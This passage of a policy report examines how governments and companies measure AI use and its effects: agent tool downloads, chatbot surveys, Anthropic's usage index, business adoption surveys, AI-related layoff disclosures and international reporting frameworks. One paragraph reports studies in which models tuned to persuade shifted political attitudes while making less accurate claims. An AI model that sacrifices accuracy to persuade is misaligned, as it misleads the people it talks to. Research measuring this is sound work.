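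Action tools made up 36 percent of all tools. Their share of downloads rose from 27 percent to 65 percent over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of tools and 90 percent of downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI tracked this growth in a trial project with the Bank of England.

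Public tools can be an early sign of wider use. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot, Claude, and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

However, a download records an installation and doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. A developer may install a tool once and use it a thousand times, or install it on ten machines and never use it. The counts also leave out private copies, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors that ordinary users switch on in a chatbot. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

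The published rise in action tools also depends on how Stein assigned downloads. The registries count downloads per server, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on that server. If a server has eight tools that edit files and two that read them, each download adds eight to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only reads files. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. A server that started with reading tools and added editing tools later would count as an editing server from the start, which would make the true rise steeper than the published one. On one of the two download registries, 13 servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so a few labelling errors could change the totals considerably.

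The spread of general-purpose tools makes this method less informative. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser to book a train or to commit fraud, and the download looks the same either way. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them. AI coding agents helped write 62 percent of new servers in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025.

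### Political information and emotional reliance

UK AISI used surveys and public posts to study effects on individuals, and reported the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters about the 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32 percent said they had researched election topics with one in the week before the vote. The institute estimates that this is 13 percent of all eligible voters, which implies that about four in ten used chatbots. These figures rely on people's memory of a particular week and don't show how much the chatbots' answers influenced them. The institute's evidence on influence comes from its randomised trials, which found chatbots about as informative as internet search.

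In its persuasion studies, researchers measured people's attitudes before and after they discussed political issues with various models. Extra training in persuasion increased the effect more than making a model larger did, and small open models with this training could rival much bigger ones. The most effective prompt, which was to fill the conversation with facts, also made the models' claims less accurate. Unlike the voter survey, which covers how people ordinarily use chatbots, these studies show what a model can do when somebody sets it up to persuade.

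Companies can study political use of their AI through their own records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the British 13 percent, because they are shares of conversations and the British figure is a share of voters. If every user has 50 conversations a week and one user in ten asks a single question about the election that week, election questions make up 0.2 percent of conversations, even though 10 percent of users have asked one. The smallest categories also contain very few cases, since 0.01 percent of 250,000 conversations is 25.

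UK AISI's census-representative survey also found that 8 percent of people used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction every week. To study emotional reliance, the institute looked at what people posted when a service failed. An outage is useful to researchers because it cuts off all users at once, for reasons unrelated to their mood.

The institute followed a Reddit forum about CharacterAI, an AI companion service. During one outage in June, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average. Many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities.

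This is good evidence that some users are strongly attached to their AI companions, but it can't be used to estimate how many. The normal rate was about 33 posts an hour, so the peak was probably a little over 1,000 an hour, in a forum with about 2.5 million members. People who join such a forum are probably keener than most users, and those who didn't mind the outage had little reason to post.

### How a company can analyse private conversations

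The company that runs a chatbot has the prompts, the answers and the time of each conversation, and can link them to an account. In a comparison of monitoring methods, Stein rates this data as having the widest coverage, although providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses of agents. But the conversations contain medical worries, business secrets and other people's names, so companies can't simply hand them over.

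Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find patterns in conversations without showing the conversations to analysts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as the topic and the language, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software turns each topic summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
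3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The tool drops groups that come from too few people.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad heading such as coding to a narrow one such as fixing errors in a web page.

When thousands of people ask for help with a tax form, the tool shows the analyst that group and its size. It drops rare topics, such as one person's dispute with a named neighbour, or merges them into broader ones. This protects that person's privacy but also hides rare harms, so a serious misuse by three people might never appear in the published results.

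Clio derives its groups from the data, which helps analysts notice uses they hadn't thought of. But the groups may differ between samples, and an indicator needs fixed categories. For its main published series, the Economic Index, Anthropic therefore also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the catalogue of occupations that AISI used for its productivity trial. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added five more measures. Claude produces these by answering set questions about each conversation, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded.

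The series began in February 2025 with about a million conversations from seven days, which Anthropic filtered to keep only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced weekly samples with continuous sampling. A single week can mislead because use varies from day to day. In the new data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends.

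The June edition also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent and guidance 11 percent. These figures describe use in detail but don't show whether anyone needed the documents.

The Index also identifies the occupation that usually performs a task, which may not be the user's own. Anthropic linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users and found that managers made up 23 percent of respondents, while management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other kinds of work. A government that used the Index to count which workers use AI would badly underestimate the number of managers.

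Anthropic acknowledges that the survey is far from representative. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30 percent of respondents, compared with 4 percent of American employment, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions. Respondents who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but the company can't rule out that enthusiasm for AI explains both the delegation and the optimism.

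### What developers promised in New Delhi

Governments have asked developers to publish more of this data. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a group of companies signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group.

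The companies promised that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. They can do so directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the aim as providing evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, which mainly covers how they manage risk.

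These accounts mention no shared definitions, minimum level of detail or penalty for failing to publish. A company could probably keep its promise by publishing one report with a few charts, but that would be little use to a statistical office that wanted a time series.

Since the summit, Anthropic has published the June edition of its Index, aggregate data from three outside studies and the analysis of political conversations. But the Index began a year before the promise, so little of it can be credited to the summit. Researchers had also analysed use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's chatbots before the summit. The promise will have achieved more if companies that had published little publish more by the Geneva summit, which is their deadline.

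### The dispute over company data

AI companies can collect a lot of usage data quickly, but they decide what to release. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) partly accepts this criticism, noting that published analyses often answer the company's questions instead of the researcher's. It adds that public datasets are skewed towards casual use.

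The choice of categories can change what the data seem to show. The Economic Index counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out. It also counts one in which the user asks for an edit and then for a more casual tone. Another researcher might call the second case collaboration and so report less automation from the same conversations, which could lead a reader worried about jobs to a different conclusion.

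Each company also has data only on its own users. Stein matched the results of several usage studies to standard groups of occupations, then compared them. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Comet is Perplexity's browser agent. An API is the connection through which other software uses a model, and tokens are the small units of text that a model processes.

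| Product | Period | What the study counts | Computing and mathematics | Education | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot (Microsoft) | 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 2024–25 | Chatbot use | 36.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude.ai (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | November 2025 | API use | 51.7% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
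| OpenRouter | 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 2025 | Queries | 30.4% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Computing's share ranges from 6.5 to 58 percent. Some of the difference is real, because programmers prefer some products to others. Some comes from the units of measurement, since a long coding session uses many more tokens than a request for a recipe. Some also comes from how activities are matched to occupations. Microsoft's method spreads a general activity across many occupations, which flattens its results. An average of the six figures would have no clear meaning.

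Biased company data can still show a trend if the bias stays the same, but the bias shifts as the mix of users changes. Anthropic reports that its early users were highly technical and that its newest users bring lower-paid tasks. If students moved from Claude to a rival, education's share of the Index would fall even if students used AI as much as before.

Giving outsiders supervised access would reduce the company's control over which questions are studied. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies: a language technology lab at Stanford, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, appendix to the post on the pilot, 2026). Anthropic ran the data collection and gave the researchers aggregated results to analyse. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Imperial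 College London audited the privacy of the process, and Anthropic found the process slower and more expensive than ordinary research.

The pilot addresses the complaint about who asks the questions, but Anthropic still chose the groups and ran the software. A privacy audit doesn't establish that the figures are accurate. To check accuracy, auditors would need to examine how the company draws its sample, then have approved reviewers label some conversations independently and compare their labels with the model's. Stein did this for agent tools, which was easier because the tools were public.

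Common categories would make companies' figures easier to compare. Several of these studies already start from O*NET, so companies could agree on one way of matching conversations to tasks and on whether to count users, conversations or tokens. They would still need to account for each company's size when combining their figures. If 10 percent of one company's 60 million users ask about health, and 30 percent of another's 20 million do, the simple average is 20 percent but the share of all users is 15 percent. The 15 percent figure assumes that nobody uses both services, which neither company can check alone. A representative survey that asked people which services they use could be used to estimate the overlap.

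Neither reform would stop a company from ending its series. Only a contract or a legal duty to publish could do that, and the New Delhi promise is voluntary.

### An independent series

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, has started a survey series that doesn't depend on company records. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes the survey, which is repeated every two months in many countries and covers how AI is spreading, how far people trust it and what they think of its effects. Some questions concern higher-stakes uses, such as whether employers expect staff to use AI and whether agents act without human oversight.

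In the first survey results, people trusted AI chatbots to act in their interest more than they trusted elected representatives, civil servants or faith leaders. Only family doctors ranked higher. People also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. Asked directly whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives, 29 percent said no, but the other 71 percent may include people who were unsure.

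A company's logs don't contain this information, and the survey can include people who never use AI. But the survey measures perceptions, which can differ greatly from events. For example, one question is whether respondents know someone who has lost a job to automation. If one person in a thousand has lost a job this way and everyone knows 100 people, about 10 percent of respondents would correctly say yes. A reader could easily mistake that for the share of people who lost jobs, which is a hundred times smaller. The share who say yes may also rise because news coverage has led people to blame AI for layoffs.

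Jackson gives no sample size for the first results, so readers can't tell how large a change between rounds must be to be meaningful. The series is also no more permanent than a company's, because a non-profit can lose its funding. Its main advantage is that an organisation with no AI product to sell sets the questions and can repeat them word for word every two months, whichever chatbot people use.

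## Official surveys and employer records

National statistical offices can sample from lists of nearly every business in the country and keep a survey going for decades. Governments also hold records that employers must file for other reasons, such as payroll tax filings and mass layoff notices. Both sources provide good counts, but governments have so far learned much less from them about how AI affects jobs.

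### The US Census Bureau's business survey

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all nonfarm businesses with employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the sample contains 1.2 million businesses and that the bureau sends the questionnaire to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. The bureau publishes results quickly, and it released figures for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026 on 22 October.

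Businesses state whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Broader wording introduced in November 2025, which covers every business function, raised the measured rate to 17 percent, the St. Louis Fed reports. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the official figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.5 percent for the two weeks ending 8 February 2026. The latest figure is 25.0 percent, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

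Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an economist at the bureau opposed switching to the better question because it meant starting a new series and losing the trend from 2023 to 2025. A statistical office can limit such losses by giving each version of a question to half the sample for a few rounds and calculating a conversion factor. A single factor would not have been enough here because the effect of the new wording differed so much between industries.

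The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order did not change legal definitions, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the former name. The examples are now business uses such as marketing, pricing and customer service, instead of technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition. The unfamiliar name could lower the number of firms that say yes, and the more recognisable examples could raise it.

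The published rate fell from 24.6 percent in the last round under the old name to 24.2 percent in the first round under the new one. But a different panel of businesses answers each round, and one panel tends to report lower AI use than the others. That panel produced the February figure of 17.5 percent, down from 18.9 percent two weeks earlier, and was due to answer again in October. It is fairer to compare each panel's rate with its own rate 12 weeks earlier, as the table does for the two panels that have answered the new question. The table assumes the rotation ran without a break.

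| Panel | November 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 | July–August 2026 | October–November 2026 (new name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| Second | 17.2% | 18.2% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 25.0% |

The share of firms that say they use AI rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two panels over the 12 weeks that included the change of name. It had risen by 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four panels before them, so the new name has probably had little effect.

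The name may have confused some of the other businesses. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9 percent of businesses were unsure after the change, although nobody has established that the name was the reason. If 25.0 percent say yes and 13.9 percent don't know, the true rate of AI use could be anywhere from 25.0 to 38.9 percent, even if every definite answer was right.

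Short movements in the series can also mislead. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo in which AI use among the largest firms seemed to have peaked at about 14 percent and fallen to 12. Under the broader question, those firms' rate rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to tell whether the earlier dip was noise or a real pause in the narrow kind of use that the old question covered.

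The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their predictions have been accurate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms' answers around the end of 2025 implied a usage rate of 22 percent six months later, and the actual rate in July 2026 was just under that. Allen's Federal Reserve note found a similar match for the first half of 2025. The question about plans may be as useful as the one about current use for a government that wants early warning of where AI is spreading.

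### Why American and European figures don't line up

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates an annual business survey across 32 countries. It differs from the American survey in several ways that affect the results. It leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and it asks whether firms use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose.

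The St. Louis Fed used the European data to work out how much the first American question had missed. Among European firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production, 35 percent in marketing and sales, and 31 percent in organising business processes. In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with an average of about 4 percent in the EU. Only Austria and Sweden were ahead of the United States on this narrow measure. Europe appeared to lead because Eurostat usually published the broad measure, which stood at around 20 percent.

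If the European ratio between broad and narrow use held in America, the narrow rate of 7 percent would have implied a broad rate of about 34 percent. The Census Bureau got 17 percent when it asked the broad question, so the change of wording closed only part of the gap. The St. Louis Fed says that leaving out the smallest firms makes little difference, and suspects that the form of the question is responsible. A manager who answers a single general question may forget the sales department's transcription tool, but would remember it on seeing "speech recognition" in a list. Two special rounds of the American survey, with longer lists of technologies or business functions, found higher rates.

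Household surveys have a similar problem. Respondents to a June 2025 Census Bureau survey reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises the result as 57 percent of Americans having used AI. If two adults in a household each have a 35 percent chance of using AI, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them does is 58 percent (1 − 0.65²). Eurostat's household survey counts individuals, and about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. The two populations could therefore have nearly the same habits despite the different figures.

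| Survey | Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Non-farm firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | The same firms, by number of jobs | The same | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| EU businesses | Firms with ten or more employees | Any of eight technologies, any purpose | About 20% (2025) |
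| US households | Adults, answering for the household | Any use, last two months | 57% (June 2025) |
| EU households | People aged 16 to 74 | Own use of generative AI | About 33% (2025) |

No simple correction converts the figures in one row into those in another. To find out whether it was ahead of its neighbours, a country would have to ask its firms the same question its neighbours ask. The UK also has its own survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), which covers how British businesses adopt AI, what holds them back and what impacts they see.

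### What businesses report about jobs

The Census Bureau has also twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase, 2.6 percent a decrease and 94.6 percent no change, and that two years later the figures were 2.3, 2.0 and 95.7 percent.

These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI. In the first round, 5.4 percent of the answers reported a change in employment, but only about 5 percent of all firms used AI. If the percentages covered all firms, nearly every user would have had to change its headcount. If they cover only AI users, the 2.0 percent that reported a decrease in the second round amount to fewer than 4 in every 1,000 American firms.

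Counting firms does not measure the change in jobs. Suppose that of 1,000 firms, 23 each add two people because of AI and 20 each cut 50. More firms have grown than shrunk, but there are 954 fewer jobs. Tabarrok notes that answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but a few very large employers could still outweigh thousands of small ones.

Executives in other countries report similar results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69 percent of their firms, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent and raise output by 0.8 percent, while employees expected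 it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

Surveys like these are good evidence that large, visible effects on staffing were rare up to early 2026. They are weak evidence about cause, because managers, like the employees in Gallup's polls, can only guess what would have happened without AI. It is easier for them to guess whether a closed call centre would have stayed open than whether the firm would have hired more graduates.

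A statistical office can do better by linking survey answers to payroll records and comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. It also needs to compare the two groups' growth before adoption, because the adopters may already have been growing faster. Suppose adopters grow by 5 percent a year and the rest by 2 percent. If the same groups grew by 4 and 1 percent before anyone adopted AI, the three-point gap already existed, and the comparison shows no sign of an effect. This check requires several years of data from before adoption and a survey question that stays the same long enough to show which firms adopted AI and when.

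### New York's question on layoff notices

New York State has tried asking employers directly when they cut jobs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to send the authorities a WARN notice before a mass layoff. New York's version applies to employers with 50 or more full-time staff that plan to lay off at least 25, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. They must generally give 90 days' notice.

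In March 2025 New York's labour department added a compulsory question to its WARN Act layoff form, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must then select the technology, such as AI or robotics (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). The trial cost little to run because employers were already filling in the form.

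According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies had filed notices after about a year, and none had ticked the box. If one in twenty companies filing notices had cut jobs partly because of automation, and all answered truthfully, the chance that none of them would tick the box would be about 1 in 3,700. Either such layoffs were rarer than that, or some employers should have ticked the box and didn't.

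There are good reasons to suspect that employers under-report AI's role in layoffs. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* cites the damage to a company's reputation. According to SHRM, the rule as first proposed would also have required employers that named AI to give the affected workers access to training, which could have cost them money. The word "contributed" is also vague, and a company that reorganises over five years and lays people off in the fourth may not know whether a new system was part of the reason.

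The notices also leave out small firms, small rounds of cuts, and jobs that disappear because nobody replaces the person who leaves. If AI mainly affects young people through reduced hiring, as some of the American evidence suggests, layoff notices would not show this even if every employer filled them out honestly.

Employers give a very different account in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. By the end of November 2026, it had attributed 142,393 of that year's cuts to AI, or 21 percent of the total, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figure was 54,694 at the same point in 2025. These are national announcements, and most came after New York's first year, so the two counts overlap only in part. The incentives also differ, because telling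 investors that AI has replaced staff can make a company look efficient, while telling the labour department may only cause it trouble. The announcements may therefore overstate AI's role and the notices understate it, and governments cannot tell from either record by how much.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Other governments have copied the idea before anyone has shown that it works. Giella reports that three states now require some disclosure of AI in layoffs. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, which requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. It applies from 1 January 2027 and leaves existing penalties unchanged. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly When AI Replaces Workers* (2026) expresses doubt that employers will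 admit AI's role. California's test may be even easier to avoid than New York's, since an employer can accept that AI contributed to a layoff and still deny that it was the cause.

In June 2026, both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's impact on hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The governor had not signed it by early September, when its supporters were pressing her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Annual reports could capture reduced hiring, which the layoff notices miss. They would also give the state a baseline from firms that have had no layoffs.

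U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on layoffs and hires they made because of AI, and on positions they decided not to fill. The bill went to committee, and no federal requirement of this kind appears to be in force. The bill's question about unfilled positions improves on New York's form, but employers would still judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

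An audit would help more than a longer form. A labour department could pick 20 layoff notices at random, interview managers and the staff who lost their jobs, and check what software each company had bought in the previous two years. Even a small audit would give some idea of how often employers wrongly left the box empty.

The UK has chosen to analyse the labour market centrally. In January 2026 the government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers on when to act. British tax records already give monthly counts of employees by industry and age, so analysts can look for unusual falls in the groups where AI should matter most without relying on what employers admit. As with the American figures on young workers, they would still have to rule out other causes.

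### Where comparable questions come from

National statistical offices rarely write survey questions from scratch. The OECD publishes model surveys on how businesses and households use digital technology, which countries are free to adapt. Eurostat's model questionnaires have more influence because EU law requires member states to supply the resulting data. The European figures are therefore comparable with one another, though not necessarily with American ones.

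For the rest of the world, much of the work happens through the ITU, whose expert group on household indicators has a subgroup on AI. According to an ITU presentation (2025), the subgroup advises that surveys cover only conscious use, since people can't report AI they don't notice, such as the system that ranks their search results. It also advises asking about particular activities instead of AI in general. The proposed indicators are whether people use AI, whether they are aware of it, how often they use it, in what area of life they use it and for what activities. The expert group extended the subgroup's mandate into 2026.

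Like the business surveys, these indicators would measure use and not effects, such as whether students who do their homework with chatbots learn less.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) could in principle fill some of the gap in data on work. Its conference of labour statisticians, which meets about every five years, sets the definitions of employment and unemployment that countries use. According to Digital Watch, the ILO's new contribution to digital statistics so far is a set of indicators on the information and communications technology (ICT) sector's workforce. ILO researchers have also estimated that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. Exposure means that AI could do some of the occupation's tasks, so the estimate is closer to a measure of what models can do than to a count of jobs changed or lost.

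The System of National Accounts 2025, the international rulebook for calculating GDP, treats AI as a kind of computer software, encourages countries to show it separately, and counts data as an asset for the first time. If a company spends $10 million building an AI system for its own use, the accounts record $10 million of investment, whether the system doubles the company's output or is never used. Any gain in output will appear elsewhere in GDP, mixed with everything else that affected the company that year. The new accounts will therefore give governments a useful, comparable figure for what economies spend on AI, but they won't measure AI's effects.

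### How a definition reaches the UN Statistical Commission

The highest international authority on statistical standards is the UN Statistical Commission, where chief statisticians meet once a year. A new definition or method usually passes through four stages:

1. The Commission sets up an expert group or gives an existing one the task.
2. The group drafts the standard and consults countries, often after trying it out in some of them.
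3. The group reports to an annual session. Reports come to the Commission for discussion and decision, for decision with little debate, or only for information. An endorsement normally comes through one of the first two routes.
4. Countries put the standard into practice, at their own pace and expense.

International statistical standards can take years to develop. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed a framework for disaster statistics in March 2026, seven years after it started the process. The expert group worked under a decision from the Commission's fiftieth session in 2019, according to the Commission's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025). It consulted countries worldwide and held annual forums for people who produce and use these statistics. A separate group on measuring wellbeing, which the Commission created in 2024, planned to send out draft chapters for consultation in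 2026.

Implementing a standard can take longer still. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) discusses help for countries that have not yet implemented the 2008 national accounts standard, let alone the 2025 one.

Some of this delay is useful, because a definition that many countries have tested is less likely to need replacing after two years, as the first American question on AI did. But the procedure is too slow to keep up with changes in AI. A group that started in 2019 and reported in 2026 would have begun three years before ChatGPT was released, and most of its examples would have been out of date by the time of the vote.

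A smaller standard might suit AI better than a full framework. In 2026 the Commission also endorsed ready-made surveys on discrimination and political participation, which national offices can use without redesigning their statistics. A short set of questions on AI use could be offered the same way, and a group could update the examples without revising the definition.

### What the Commission decided in 2026

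At its session of 3–6 March 2026, the Commission dealt with AI mainly as a user of statistics. Its most specific decision was to support a new group, hosted by Rwanda's statistical institute, that will work on the "AI-readiness" of official data, making the figures easy for AI systems to find and interpret correctly. In other decisions, it called for clearer descriptions of data, safeguards on confidentiality, and rules to keep AI tools in national health information systems safe.

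Measuring AI came before the session only for information. The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of 14 international and regional agencies, submitted a report with new and revised indicators on AI use, employment and the ICT sector's greenhouse gas emissions. It stressed an urgent need for new indicators on both AI use and environmental impact. The Commission "took note" of the report, as it does with every information item, but this does not make the indicators an agreed standard. The Commission has endorsed the Partnership's existing core list of more than 50 ICT indicators, according to an ITU (2025) presentation, and the new ones could be added to that list.

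None of the 2026 decisions set up work on AI's effects on employment, wages, public services or the environment. The provisional agenda for the next session, on 23–26 February 2027 in New York, includes a report from the group on AI-readiness but no item on ICT statistics. The committee on business and trade statistics will also report and could propose a common question on business use of AI. If the Commission set up a new group on AI's effects at that session, and the group took as long as the one on disasters, countries would have an agreed framework in 2034.

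## Company reports on how they manage AI risk

Governments rely mostly on what AI companies choose to disclose to learn how the companies look for dangers in their systems and who can stop a release. Official surveys count AI users and collect information from employers about jobs, but they don't cover these practices. The Hiroshima framework, the OECD's voluntary questionnaire, gives the companies' disclosures a common format.

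### From the draft to the launch

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. According to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the G7 committed in March 2024 to monitoring how organisations applied the code, and the OECD developed a questionnaire for this purpose.

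The OECD tried out a draft between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and auditing firms. It kept their answers confidential so that they could be frank. Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and close match with the code, but they also had many complaints, which the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) counts:

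- Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, including bullet points and links.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted a closer match with other voluntary commitments.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about exposing commercial secrets.

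In response, the G7 planned to compare the draft with other frameworks, shorten it, build an online form and create a brand for participants, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework opened in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD (2025) announced that companies could provide "comparable information" about their risk practices for the first time.

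The launch version had 39 questions and allowed links, but still had no length limit. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Most of the interviewees had written their company's answers, and many said that the purpose of some questions was unclear and that they didn't know how much detail to give. Both problems had been identified in the pilot five months before the launch.

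### What the first reports contained

The questionnaire groups the code's 11 actions under seven themes. The table combines Bogen and colleagues' description of the questions with the main findings from the first 20 reports, which the OECD summarises in *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

| Theme | What organisations describe | What the OECD found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they find, test for and assess risks | Methods varied widely, and larger firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole |
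| Risk management and information security | How they handle security weaknesses and privacy incidents | Organisations combined several safeguards, such as data filtering, secure test environments and gradual release |
| Transparency | What they publish about their systems' abilities and limits | Consumer companies published documents, while firms selling to other businesses mainly disclosed information in contracts |
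| Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, and what happens when something goes wrong | Many had dedicated teams, committees, board oversight and response plans |
| Content authentication | How users learn that content comes from AI | Most told users, but only some larger firms were piloting tools such as watermarks |
| Research and investment | Their work on AI safety and risks to society | Work covered areas such as cybersecurity and bias detection |
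| Human and global interests | How they spread AI's benefits and help users understand it | Projects covered healthcare, education, accessibility and climate |

These findings are useful as a catalogue of methods, which a company that has never tested its systems can use to learn how others do it. The findings are less reliable as evidence of progress. The OECD concluded that investment in AI safety research was growing, but one round of reports can't establish a trend, and companies have a reason to describe their efforts as expanding.

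The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 reports, according to its abstract. The OECD's website now describes it as covering all 25 reports from 2025, but the other five organisations filed after the analysis appeared.

Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the reports and were more critical. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help readers judge whether the programmes worked. Some leading model developers, which face the most public scrutiny, gave short answers with links to their own documents. If a company later edits a linked page, its answer changes and readers may not notice.

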